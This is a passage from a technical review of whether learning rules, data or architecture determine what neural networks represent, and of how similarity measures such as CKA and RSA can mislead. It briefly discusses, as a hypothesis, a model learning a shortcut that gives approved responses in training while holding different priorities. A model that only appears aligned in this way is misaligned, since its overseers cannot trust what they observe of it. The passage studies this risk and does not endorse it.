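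Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the Bayesian posterior, the probability of getting each function by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. Direct sampling would take far too long, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes random networks of unlimited width. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the posterior's draws. For the most common functions, the probabilities under the two methods were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The researchers concluded that SGD is not the main source of the network's bias towards good solutions, though the optimizer and its settings had smaller effects. The pattern also held for other architectures, including on clothing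 images and film reviews.

This is good evidence that the learning rule has little effect on ordinary test performance. It is weaker evidence about unusual inputs, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images and 10,000 examples leave little doubt about how to read most digits. A factor of ten is tiny on a scale that runs to 10⁻³⁰, but it could matter to someone worried about a rare failure. One comparison in the same study also showed less agreement. The neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network, never produced the functions that made up about a third of SGD's runs.

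Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), trained networks without gradients. Their simplest method, guess and check, draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and repeats until the network fits the training data. They used LeNet, a small image network, with more than 10,000 weights. Because guessing is slow, they used only 2 to 32 training images from two classes, and 10,000 test images. The network could have fit the training images while getting every test image wrong, yet the guessed networks performed about as well as those trained with SGD.

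That result compares networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights in each layer, as Chiang and colleagues explain in their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*. Without this matching, SGD would generalise much better than guessing, because most successful guesses only just fit the data. So the learning rule affects how low the loss gets, even if it adds little once the loss is fixed. For larger training sets, they replaced guessing with searches that improve the weights step by step without a gradient. Those networks also generalised about as well as SGD's, but Chiang and colleagues say that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis.

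*Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that networks generalise because of the way their weights translate into functions. Most random settings of an ordinary network compute simple functions, and simple functions that fit the data tend to generalise. Chiang's result held when the loss function was changed but disappeared with an architecture built to have no bias towards simple functions. If this is right, the experiment supports the view that learning rules are interchangeable but counts against Betker's view that only the dataset matters, because much of the generalisation comes from the architecture.

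Other researchers dispute the basic finding. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, report that Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in Chiang's experiments and found guess and check inferior to gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks. Alexander and colleagues then proved that the answer to their title question can be yes or no. They studied matrix factorization, in which a model has to reconstruct a simple (low-rank) matrix from too few measurements. In their experiments on width, for instance, the model had 15 measurements from which to reconstruct the 25 entries of a 5 × 5 matrix.

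As the model gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the data. In the two-weight example, suppose one draws *w*₁ and *w*₂ independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, and keeps only the pairs with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5. The output for (2, −1) is still as scattered as before, because it is statistically independent of the output for (1, 2). The same thing happens in a very wide factorization, where random draws produce matrices with nearly independent entries, though gradient descent still generalises well. Making the model deeper helps guess and check, because a product of many random matrices is usually close to a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. If the true matrix is also rank-one, the chance that a guess that fits the data generalises badly shrinks in proportion to 1/depth. The proofs need restrictive assumptions, such as linear layers in the case of depth,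 but they show that gradient descent is essential in some cases and not in others.

The newest result favours the volume hypothesis. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive, with weights drawn uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data. If a small network of width *w* and depth *d* could explain the data, a random solution in a large network of width *W* and depth *D* has an error rate of at most roughly *wdWD*/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. This is because there are an enormous number of ways to build the small network into the large one, and together they take up more volume than the bad solutions. For *w* = 10, *d* = 3, *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 10, the product *wdWD* is 300,000, before constants and logarithmic factors, whereas the large network has about 10 million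 weights. A version of the bound holds even if some of the labels are corrupted.

The bound gets worse as *W* grows, so it does not contradict Alexander and colleagues, who widened the model while keeping the number of measurements fixed. Together, these results make it plausible that many learning rules would lead to similar behaviour on familiar inputs, at least when there are enough data and a simple explanation exists. They provide weaker support for an inference from brains to AI. If the architecture determines which solutions take up the most parameter space, the architectural differences between a cortex and a transformer could matter even if their different learning rules do not.

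### When equal predictions force equal representations

Two networks that behave alike may still represent their inputs differently. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which they cannot. They apply to models, including most language models, that turn an input *x* into a vector **f**(*x*), assign each possible output *y* a vector **g**(*y*), and compute

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(**f**(*x*) · **g**(*y*)).

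In a language model, **f**(*x*) is the final internal representation of the text so far, and each token *y* has a vector **g**(*y*). For a fixed reference token *y*₀, the logarithm of *p*(*y* | *x*)/*p*(*y*₀ | *x*) is **f**(*x*) · (**g**(*y*) − **g**(*y*₀)), so each other token gives one linear equation for **f**(*x*). If the differences **g**(*y*) − **g**(*y*₀) span the representation space, these equations determine **f**(*x*). If a second model assigns the same probabilities to every output for every input, its representation **f**′(*x*) satisfies equations with the same log-ratios, so **f**(*x*) = *A***f**′(*x*), where *A* is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input.

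The diversity condition requires that the vectors span the whole space. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the language model GPT-2 meets it easily, since it has about 50,000 tokens and representations with far fewer dimensions. The theorem does not depend on how either model was trained. If two learning rules produced exactly the same predictions, the final representations would have to be the same up to a linear map, which is nearly the strongest result a defender of the claim could want.

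But real models never make exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that close predictions don't guarantee similar representations. They measured the gap between two models' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the probabilities are identical. They constructed a second model with the same clusters of inputs as the first, but arranged differently. Lengthening the **g** vectors makes both models more confident, and as the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The representations remained just as different, with an average correlation of about 0.001 or less even after the best linear matching.

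The problem comes from outputs to which both models assign very low probability. If one model gives "horse" a probability of one in ten thousand for a picture of a truck and another gives it one in a million, they place trucks quite differently relative to horses, but this barely affects the KL divergence between them or either model's training loss. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss with quite different representations. Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance, based on the variance of differences in log-probability, and proved that models close by this measure must have similar representations.

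A milder version of the problem appears in practice. Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 had nearly identical test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other between cars and horses. After linear matching, the average correlation between their representations was 0.55. This example is less striking than the theorem because the networks' predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The representations also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room to arrange ten classes sensibly. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

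Changing the random seed rearranged the clusters even though both networks used the same learning rule. The theorem also covers only the final representation, and no one has yet proved a similar result for the earlier layers.

### How a simpler, wrong solution can win

*You Are What You Eat* explains how a preference for simple solutions, which has looked beneficial so far, could also go wrong. On its account, patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and training builds the internal structures that determine how a model generalises. Models tend to start with patterns that explain more of the data. Small language models, for example, learn which word tends to follow which before they learn longer sequences and then more abstract structures such as nested brackets.

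The paper uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, to describe how a simple solution *u* competes with a more accurate but more complex solution *v*. The theory gives each solution a learning coefficient, λ, which is lower when a broader region of nearby weights works almost as well. After *n* training examples, the logarithm of the Bayesian odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

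(λᵥ − λᵤ) log *n* − (ℓᵤ − ℓᵥ) *n*,

where ℓ is the average loss per example. Simplicity counts in proportion to log *n* and accuracy in proportion to *n*, so accuracy wins eventually, but possibly not for a long time. Suppose the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.01 and its learning coefficient is lower by 5. After 1,000 examples the odds still favour it by roughly 45 billion to one, and the accurate solution takes the lead only after about 4,200.

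The formula describes Bayesian inference, not SGD, and *You Are What You Eat* acknowledges that the two can differ. It treats further training steps as roughly analogous to further examples, which is a hypothesis. A related effect appears in ordinary gradient descent, for a different reason. If the second training case in the two-weight example is changed to the input (0.2, −0.1), still with the target 0, the only perfect solution is still (1, 2). But this input is a tenth as long as (2, −1), so learning from it is a hundred times slower than from the first case. Starting from (2, −1), gradient descent soon gets close to (3, 1) and then moves slowly towards (1, 2). Stopping training early would give a solution that the data rule out, while an optimizer that corrects for the difference in scale would reach (1, 2) much sooner. The learning rule can therefore matter even when the data specify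 a unique answer.

The paper's main evidence from real networks comes from Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. The networks first approached a simple solution that worked for new relationships, and later moved to a more complex one that memorised the relationships in the training set. This fits the theory, but here the simple, less accurate solution was the one that generalised. Whether a bias towards simplicity is dangerous therefore depends on which solution the designers wanted.

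*You Are What You Eat* suggests that human values may often not be the easiest solution for a model to learn. They involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a shortcut that gives the approved response in nearly every training example might be easier. The paper does not measure any model's values, so this mechanism is hypothetical. If it does operate, even a dataset that describes good conduct perfectly could produce a model with different priorities, which would depend partly on the architecture, the learning rule and when training stopped.

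## How representations are compared, and what a similarity score cannot show

The representations of two networks trained by different learning rules cannot be compared neuron by neuron, because neuron 12 in one has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the other, and the networks may have different numbers of neurons. Researchers instead show both networks the same inputs, record their activity, and compute a similarity metric, a single number for how alike the two sets of activity are. Most of the evidence on whether representations converge consists of such numbers, so it is limited by what they leave out.

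### Four measures

We put system A's activity in a matrix *X* with one row per input and one column per neuron, and system B's in a matrix *Y* with the same rows. We then subtract the average from each column.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures the distance between system A's responses to every pair of inputs, does the same for system B, and correlates the two lists of distances. If both systems respond similarly to two dogs and very differently to a dog and a lorry, the correlation will be high. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is similar, but its usual linear version uses inner products instead of distances. Procrustes distance rotates one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Regression predicts A's activity from weighted sums of the activity of B's neurons, and the score is the share of A's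 variance that the predictions explain.

| Measure | Formula | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | correlation, over all pairs of inputs, of *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) with *d*(*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*) | rotation, shift and uniform scaling (with Euclidean distance) |
| Linear CKA | ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖) | the same |
| Procrustes distance (squared) | smallest ‖*X* − *YQ*‖² over all rotations *Q*, after scaling so that ‖*X*‖ = ‖*Y*‖ = 1 | the same |
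| Regression (*R*²) | 1 − smallest ‖*X* − *YW*‖² / ‖*X*‖² over all matrices *W* | any invertible linear change to B, and anything extra that B encodes |

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and rotations include reflections. Renumbering the neurons is one such rotation, so none of the measures depends on how the neurons are numbered.

RSA can also use a rank correlation, which ignores any stretching that keeps the distances in the same order. With CKA, however, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that such stretching alone can make two models fail the test, even though every input keeps the same nearest neighbours.

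Of the four measures, regression ignores the most differences between representations, which causes problems when there are many neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure which ignores every invertible linear change gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are test inputs. They also trained ten image networks from different random weights and checked how often each layer's best match in another network was the corresponding layer. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA and 45.4% with regression, which explains much of CKA's popularity.

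### How unrelated priorities can score 0.99

Suppose system A encodes (3*a*, *b*) and system B encodes (3*a*, *c*), where *a*, *b* and *c* are uncorrelated features with mean zero and unit variance. Averaged over inputs, *Y*ᵀ*X* has a single nonzero entry, 9, so the numerator of linear CKA is 9² = 81. *X*ᵀ*X* has diagonal entries 9 and 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(81 + 1) = √82, and *Y*ᵀ*Y* has the same norm. Linear CKA is therefore 81/82, or about 0.99, even though *b* and *c* are uncorrelated.

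Suppose *a* is the subject of a request, *b* is whether granting it would hurt somebody, and *c* is whether granting it would please the person asking. If A decides by *b* and B decides by *c*, their decisions may be unrelated. This difference barely lowers the CKA score because CKA weights a shared feature by its variance in A times its variance in B, which gives the subject of the request 81 times the weight of a feature with unit variance. If *a* had the same variance as *b* and *c*, the score would be 0.5.

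The weighting can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a system C encodes (*a*, 3*b*), which is the same information as A with the strengths swapped.

| Measure | A and B (different second feature) | A and C (same two features) |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is identical, 2 is the maximum) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Regression *R*² | 0.9 | 1 |

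The RSA figures use squared distances and assume that the features are independent and have the same distribution. A is much closer to B than to C on three of the four measures, and regression gives the right order only by a small margin.

A and C differ by an invertible linear map of the kind that the identifiability theorems leave open. Two models could therefore satisfy the theorems and still have a CKA of 0.22. Neither a low score nor a high one settles whether data and objective fix what a network represents.

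### Simple features take up more of the activity

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that trained networks do not give equally important features equal variance. They trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about a string of 32 binary digits. The easy question was whether one particular digit was a 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new strings. According to their later review with Yuxuan Li, *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%, close to the nine-to-one ratio between *a* and *b* in the example.

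The hard feature still affected the network's answers, however. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden activity along the direction for one feature, they could reverse every answer about that feature without changing any answer about the other. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift, as expected if that feature accounts for less of the activity.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another part arises because networks can compute a hard feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of each other, so two networks can solve the same problem with different internal patterns. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, although the networks learned both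 perfectly. If this carries over to larger models, a consideration that decides only rare cases, such as whether a request would cause serious harm, might have little effect on a similarity score.

These biases can make RSA reverse the expected order of similarity. Networks that answered the same hard questions often scored as less similar to each other than to networks that answered only easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues also describe a network trained on both an easy and a hard question that scored as very similar to one trained on the easy question alone.

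For comparisons of learning rules, the most worrying detail is that the effect of dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, depends on the optimizer. Lampinen and colleagues found that with dropout, the easy feature still took up more variance under SGD and AdaGrad, while the hard feature took up slightly more under Adam at moderate dropout rates. Without dropout, the three optimizers gave similar results. So changing the optimizer can alter how much variance each feature takes up, and therefore the similarity score, even when the networks answer the same questions equally well.

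### The same behaviour from different representations

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how far representations can differ while behaviour stays the same in linear networks with one hidden layer. If *W*₁ feeds the hidden layer and *W*₂ reads it out, then for any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ changes the hidden activity but not the output. The hidden layer can also carry activity that does not affect the output. Together, these allow almost any hidden representation. To illustrate this, Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the hidden activities, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

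Suppose the correct output is *a*. One network has the hidden activity (*a*, 0), another has (*a*, 3*b*), and both read out only the first number. They always give the same output, but their linear CKA is 1/√82, or about 0.11. Conversely, two networks with the hidden activity (*a*, *b*) have a CKA of 1 even if one reads out *a* and the other *b*, because CKA compares only the hidden activity, which doesn't show which feature controls the output.

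Something similar holds for nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits. They then rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 of the images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the class it predicted for any training image.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, manipulated the similarity scores directly. They trained an existing image classifier further to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. They could make all the layers look alike, make them all look different, or make the grid of scores show a carrot or a Christmas tree. Accuracy, originally 85.9%, stayed between 84.3% and 85.7%. In a simpler test, they moved the representations of one group of images away from the rest, in a direction that did not affect how a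 linear classifier sorted them. CKA between the original and altered representations fell towards zero, although the same classifier still sorted over 90% of each set correctly. Moving the representation of one image among tens of thousands far enough also lowered the score.

Davari and colleagues say that some of these transformations may not arise in many applications, but less contrived changes can have similar effects. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can reduce CKA to zero between networks that compute the same function. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), irrelevant noise can also lower CKA between representations that are otherwise identical.

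The results for linear networks show which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. Braun and colleagues looked for pressures that would rule out the arbitrary solutions. They found that robustness to noise in the weights does so, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. In the example with output *a*, suppose each readout weight fluctuates randomly with variance σ². A hidden layer that encodes (*a*, *kb*) then has an extra expected squared error of σ²(1 + *k*²), which is smallest when *k* is zero and the layer no longer encodes the irrelevant feature. A brain with noisy synapses and a network whose training favours small weights might therefore arrive at similar representations. If so, the data would determine those representations, but only because something in how each system learns made it discard the alternatives.

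### Scores that depend on the test images

RSA compares the distances between representations, and two systems can have the same distances for different reasons. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both shape and shine, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both. On a set of such pictures, a system that encodes only shape will look similar under RSA to one that encodes only shine. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* and then produce the effect in real networks.

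Researchers trained one network on ordinary photographs from ten classes, and another on the same photographs with a single added pixel whose position revealed the class. The second network relied entirely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly with it and little better than chance without it. The researchers had placed the pixels so that the distances between pixel positions matched the distances between the classes in the ordinary network. The representational similarity analysis (RSA) score between the two networks was close to the score between two ordinary networks when the images included the pixel, but low when they did not.

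The researchers then repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. A network that relied on a small added patch matched the monkeys' neural activity as well as one that had learned from natural images. When they put the patches in positions unrelated to the neural distances, the score fell.

One could fairly object that Dujmović and colleagues chose the positions to get this result, and that natural photographs contain no such pixels. They reply that natural categories form hierarchies, with animals on one side and inanimate objects on the other, so many unrelated features could follow the same broad pattern. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to test systems on images in which the suspected features vary independently, but it does not show how much of any published score comes from confounds.

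### Checks on a score

Using several measures helps if they ignore different things, as regression and CKA do for systems A and C, but it helps less if they all depend on variance. *Contravariance Theory* shows that a high linear CKA implies high similarity by Procrustes and by ridge regression (regression that penalises large weights), so agreement among the three adds less than it appears to. Giving every feature equal weight would lower the *R*² between A and B from 0.9 to 0.5, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that many components of a network's activity are just noise, which equal weighting would also count. When measures disagree, there may be no neutral way to choose between them. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that RSA underdetermines which mechanism a brain uses partly for this reason. In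 one comparison of learning rules, the choice of analysis reversed the result.

A shuffled baseline can reveal how much of a similarity score reflects real correspondence between two systems. It pairs each input in one system with a random input in the other, so the score should be low, but it may not be. If neurons greatly outnumber inputs, random activity puts every pair of inputs at about the same distance, and two unrelated systems can have a CKA close to 1. This problem also inflates scores for large models, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version of CKA to address it. The number of inputs needed for a stable score depends on the measure. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while a version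 that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000.

An untrained baseline shows how much similarity comes from the architecture and the inputs without learning. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with one that had memorised random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers scored fairly high in both comparisons, though their filters looked drastically different. In the experiment with binary digits, a linear readout could recover the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. If two learning rules produce similar representations mainly of features like that one, we can infer little about learning from the similarity.

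The noise ceiling is the score that comparable systems reach with each other, such as the brains of different people or networks that differ only in their random seed. It can be used to test whether changing the learning rule matters more than changing the seed, as far as the measure can detect. But when the ceiling is low, a network can reach it without having the same abilities. Networks trained on the same hard questions had low RSA scores with each other, and networks trained on easy questions had higher scores with those networks even though they couldn't answer the hard questions. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* provides methods for brain studies that treat both subjects and stimuli as random samples, so that conclusions extend to new subjects and stimuli. These methods protect against a lucky choice of images, but not against a confound present throughout the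 collection.

New inputs can also reveal differences that did not show up in the original test. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, trained a network to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline. The network was right 99.95% of the time, and people were right 88% of the time. In several tests, changing the width or colour of the lines reduced the network's accuracy almost to chance, whereas people did just as well with white lines as with black ones. Another network, which processed only small patches of the drawing, reached nearly 90%, so the task did not require following the outline.

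Causal tests come closest to showing what a system uses. In model stitching, a researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trainable adapter layer. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) compares this kind of direct matching with similarity indices such as CKA. Stitching would reveal the difference between A and B, since B's later layers depend on *c* and no adapter can recover it from (3*a*, *b*). A successful stitch is less informative. If A encoded *c* but never used it, B's later layers would work well on A's activity, yet the two systems would still make different choices.

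Intervening on a feature within each system avoids this problem, because it tests whether that system's output depends on the feature. But Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose which features to intervene on, and that a strong intervention on one feature can mask the contribution of another. A successful intervention therefore shows that a feature matters, but other features may matter too.

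### What a high score supports

A similarity score that is well above the untrained and shuffled baselines, close to the noise ceiling, and stable across varied inputs is good evidence that training led both systems to arrange those inputs in a similar way along the features that dominate their activity. If the two systems had learned by different rules, this would support the claim that data and objectives, rather than learning rules, determine what networks represent. The score does not show whether the systems also share weaker features or use the same mechanism. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that standard alignment measures cannot distinguish networks with the same circuits from networks whose aggregate outputs merely look the same.

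Separately trained systems often have similar representations, though they need not. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. The easiest features may dominate every system's representations, whatever else the system computes, or there may be real constraints on which representations a learning system can efficiently use or is likely to reach. A high overall similarity score is consistent with both explanations, but the second would be much better news for anyone hoping to apply lessons from brains to AI, because the agreement might then extend to the features that matter for behaviour.

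The overall similarity score is mostly irrelevant to comparing values. Removing *a* from both A and B would lower the CKA of what remains from 0.99 to 0, but researchers can only remove features they have thought of. It makes more sense to start with the systems' choices, intervene on one system to find which features drive its choices, and then test whether the same features drive the other's.

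## Experiments that change the learning rule and compare representations

Most experiments that change the learning rule and compare the resulting representations have used small networks. Researchers have also mostly asked which network more closely resembles a brain, a slightly different question from whether the networks resemble each other.

### Recurrent networks compared with monkeys

Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025) make the best-controlled comparison in *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* They trained recurrent networks on tasks that monkeys had performed in earlier neural recording studies. The monkeys made context-dependent decisions in one task (Mante et al., 2013) and reaching movements in another (Sussillo et al., 2015). Some networks learned by backpropagation through time (BPTT) and others by e-prop, which drops the parts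 of the gradient that pass through other neurons. The architecture, task and starting weights were the same for both.

Liu and colleagues measured each network's accuracy and its distance from the recordings throughout training, so they could compare the rules at equal accuracy. They used angular Procrustes distance, which ranges from 0 for identical representations to about 1.57. The table gives the distances for the reaching task, at a normalised accuracy of about 0.8. The starting scale multiplies the default initial weights of the recurrent and output connections.

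| Starting scale | Backpropagation through time | E-prop | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.529 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.407 | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | 0.428 | 0.432 | 0.508 |

The distances under backpropagation and e-prop never differ by more than 0.014, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Changing the scale of the starting weights moves the distance by up to 0.063 under backpropagation and 0.054 under e-prop, about four times as much as changing the rule. Liu and colleagues report that architecture can also matter more than the rule. The two rules also score nearly the same on two other measures, with 0.152 and 0.154 on CKA and 0.272 and 0.273 on canonical correlation analysis, which finds matching linear combinations of neurons.

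The four-to-one ratio depends on what the experimenters chose to vary. The starting scales range widely, from zero to one and a half times the default, whereas e-prop is similar to backpropagation through time. Liu and colleagues describe it as roughly backpropagation with a lower learning rate plus some error, and their e-prop networks were indeed more similar to backpropagation networks trained with a learning rate of 0.0001 than to those trained with 0.001. The agreement is therefore partly expected, because the two rules follow much the same gradient.

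To judge how good these distances are, Liu and colleagues split the recorded neurons into two groups and measured the distance between them. This comparison used fewer neurons than the first, so the numbers in the two tables are not directly comparable. The new table includes a third set of recordings, from Hatsopoulos and colleagues (2007).

| Recordings | Neurons against other neurons | Backpropagation through time | E-prop | Untrained |
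|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sussillo | 0.373 | 0.406 | 0.411 | 0.498 |
| Mante | 0.704 | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.800 |
| Hatsopoulos | 0.401 | 0.395 | 0.442 | 0.538 |

On the Sussillo recordings, backpropagation closed 74% of the gap between the untrained network and the neurons' agreement with each other, and e-prop closed 70%. On the Mante recordings, the figures are 82% and 76%. The two rules differed more on the Hatsopoulos recordings, where backpropagation closed the whole gap and e-prop closed only 70% of it. That difference of 0.047 may be partly noise, since the standard deviations are 0.020 and 0.030. But e-prop's average was not closer to the neurons than backpropagation's in any of the seven comparisons in these two tables, so e-prop may have a small real disadvantage that is too small to establish from a handful of training runs.

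Two networks that are equally far from a brain can still be quite different from each other. If each is 0.40 from the monkeys' neurons, they can be up to 0.80 apart by the triangle inequality. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the networks directly, and found that they had similar dynamics and spectra of recurrent weights.

The same study contains evidence that some rules are not interchangeable. Liu and colleagues also tried node perturbation, which adds random noise to the neurons and reinforces whatever noise improved the result, and evolutionary strategies, which search for better weights by trial and error. At equal accuracy, both ended up farther from the recordings than e-prop and backpropagation did. Liu and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign of progress in designing plausible rules, but it also means that learning the task does not guarantee a particular representation.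 Node perturbation ended up farther away even though, under ideal conditions, it follows the true gradient on average. The noise in its individual updates may be enough to lead the network to a different representation.

### A feedback rule that came closer than backpropagation

Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, report that their own learning rule does better than backpropagation on the Mante recordings. The rule builds on direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through fixed random weights. They replaced each set of random weights with a small network that learns to predict the right answer from that layer's activity. The gradient of this small network converts the output error into an error for the layer, so the feedback depends on the layer's current activity.

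The change makes the rule much more effective. On ImageNet, a 32-layer image network trained with the modified rule reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for direct feedback alignment and 69.2% for backpropagation. Errors still travelled by backpropagation within each of the network's three blocks. For the comparison with monkeys, Lin and colleagues trained recurrent networks with their rule and with backpropagation through time. Once accuracy was high, the networks trained with their rule had consistently lower Procrustes distances from the recordings than those trained with backpropagation through time.

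This evidence is thin so far. It comes from one dataset and three training runs, Lin and colleagues present it as a graph without a statistical test, and they have an interest in the rule doing well. It is also unclear why the rule would produce representations more similar to the brain's than backpropagation does. The rule gets its accuracy by imitating backpropagation's error signals more closely than direct feedback alignment does, so one might expect it at most to match backpropagation's similarity to the brain. If the result holds up, it will count against the claim that learning rules are interchangeable, because the two rules produced different representations at the same accuracy.

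### Vision networks compared with human brain scans

Comparisons in vision cover more learning rules but are less well controlled. Lv, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing*, trained image networks by backpropagation and four alternatives, and compared them with brain scans of people looking at pictures from several categories. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 79%, but every network's similarity to the brain was between 0.79 and 0.82. On its face, this strongly supports the claim that the learning rule doesn't matter.

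Lv and colleagues listed the distances between categories in the network and in the brain, and scored the resemblance by the cosine similarity of the two lists. This score is misleading because distances are never negative, so even unrelated lists get a high cosine. If the average distance in each list is twice the standard deviation, two unrelated lists will score about 2²/(2² + 1) = 0.8. Lv and colleagues do not report a score for an untrained network or for shuffled categories, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.8 they found reflects a real resemblance. The network with the lowest accuracy had the highest score, 0.813.

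A series of papers by independent researcher Nils Leutenegger includes an untrained network and a wider range of learning rules. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), Leutenegger trained copies of one small convolutional network (CNN) on 8,000 small photographs with four rules, then used RSA to compare each copy with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures of objects. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process visual input.

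| Rule | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 57.4% |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% |
| None (untrained) | 10.0% |

These accuracies are too far apart for a fair comparison, and the copies differed in other ways. Backpropagation used Adam and feedback alignment used SGD, and the networks trained with two of the rules started from larger weights than the others. The networks trained by predictive coding and spike timing also used backpropagation in their last layers.

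### How the headline results came apart

In May 2026, Leutenegger's *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* reported that training made the networks less similar to V1, and that backpropagation reduced the similarity far more than predictive coding or spike-timing-dependent plasticity did. Local learning rules seemed to preserve a similarity to the brain that backpropagation destroyed.

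A correction in August withdrew this finding. The networks contained batch normalisation layers, which rescale activity using averages collected during training. Because of a software defect, the networks trained by predictive coding and spike timing instead rescaled each batch of test images using that batch's own statistics, which removed the drift the study was trying to measure. With the defect fixed, predictive coding reduced similarity to V1 by 0.040, more than backpropagation's 0.031. Even the corrected figure is weak evidence about predictive coding as a learning rule, because the first layer's weights had moved by only about 2% and the third layer's had not changed.

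The claim that an untrained network resembles V1 better than a trained one depends on image size. The untrained network's RSA score was about 0.03 higher than that of the network trained by backpropagation, but only for pictures 224 pixels wide. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) found no difference at 32 pixels, the width of the training pictures. The untrained network's score of 0.053 was also about the same as the 0.054 obtained by describing each picture only by its average brightness.

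*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, November 2026) traced the untrained network's remaining advantage to how the analysis handled the baseline activity of each voxel (a small block of brain tissue in a scan). Suppose two pictures produce the opposite patterns (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1) across three voxels. Their correlation is −1. If the voxels also have a constant baseline of (10, 0, −10), the recorded patterns are (11, −2, −9) and (9, 2, −11), and the correlation rises to 0.94. RSA then mostly measures how strongly each picture drives the shared baseline pattern, which depends more on contrast than on what the picture shows. The distances in the untrained network happened to depend more on this kind of overall strength than those in the trained network.

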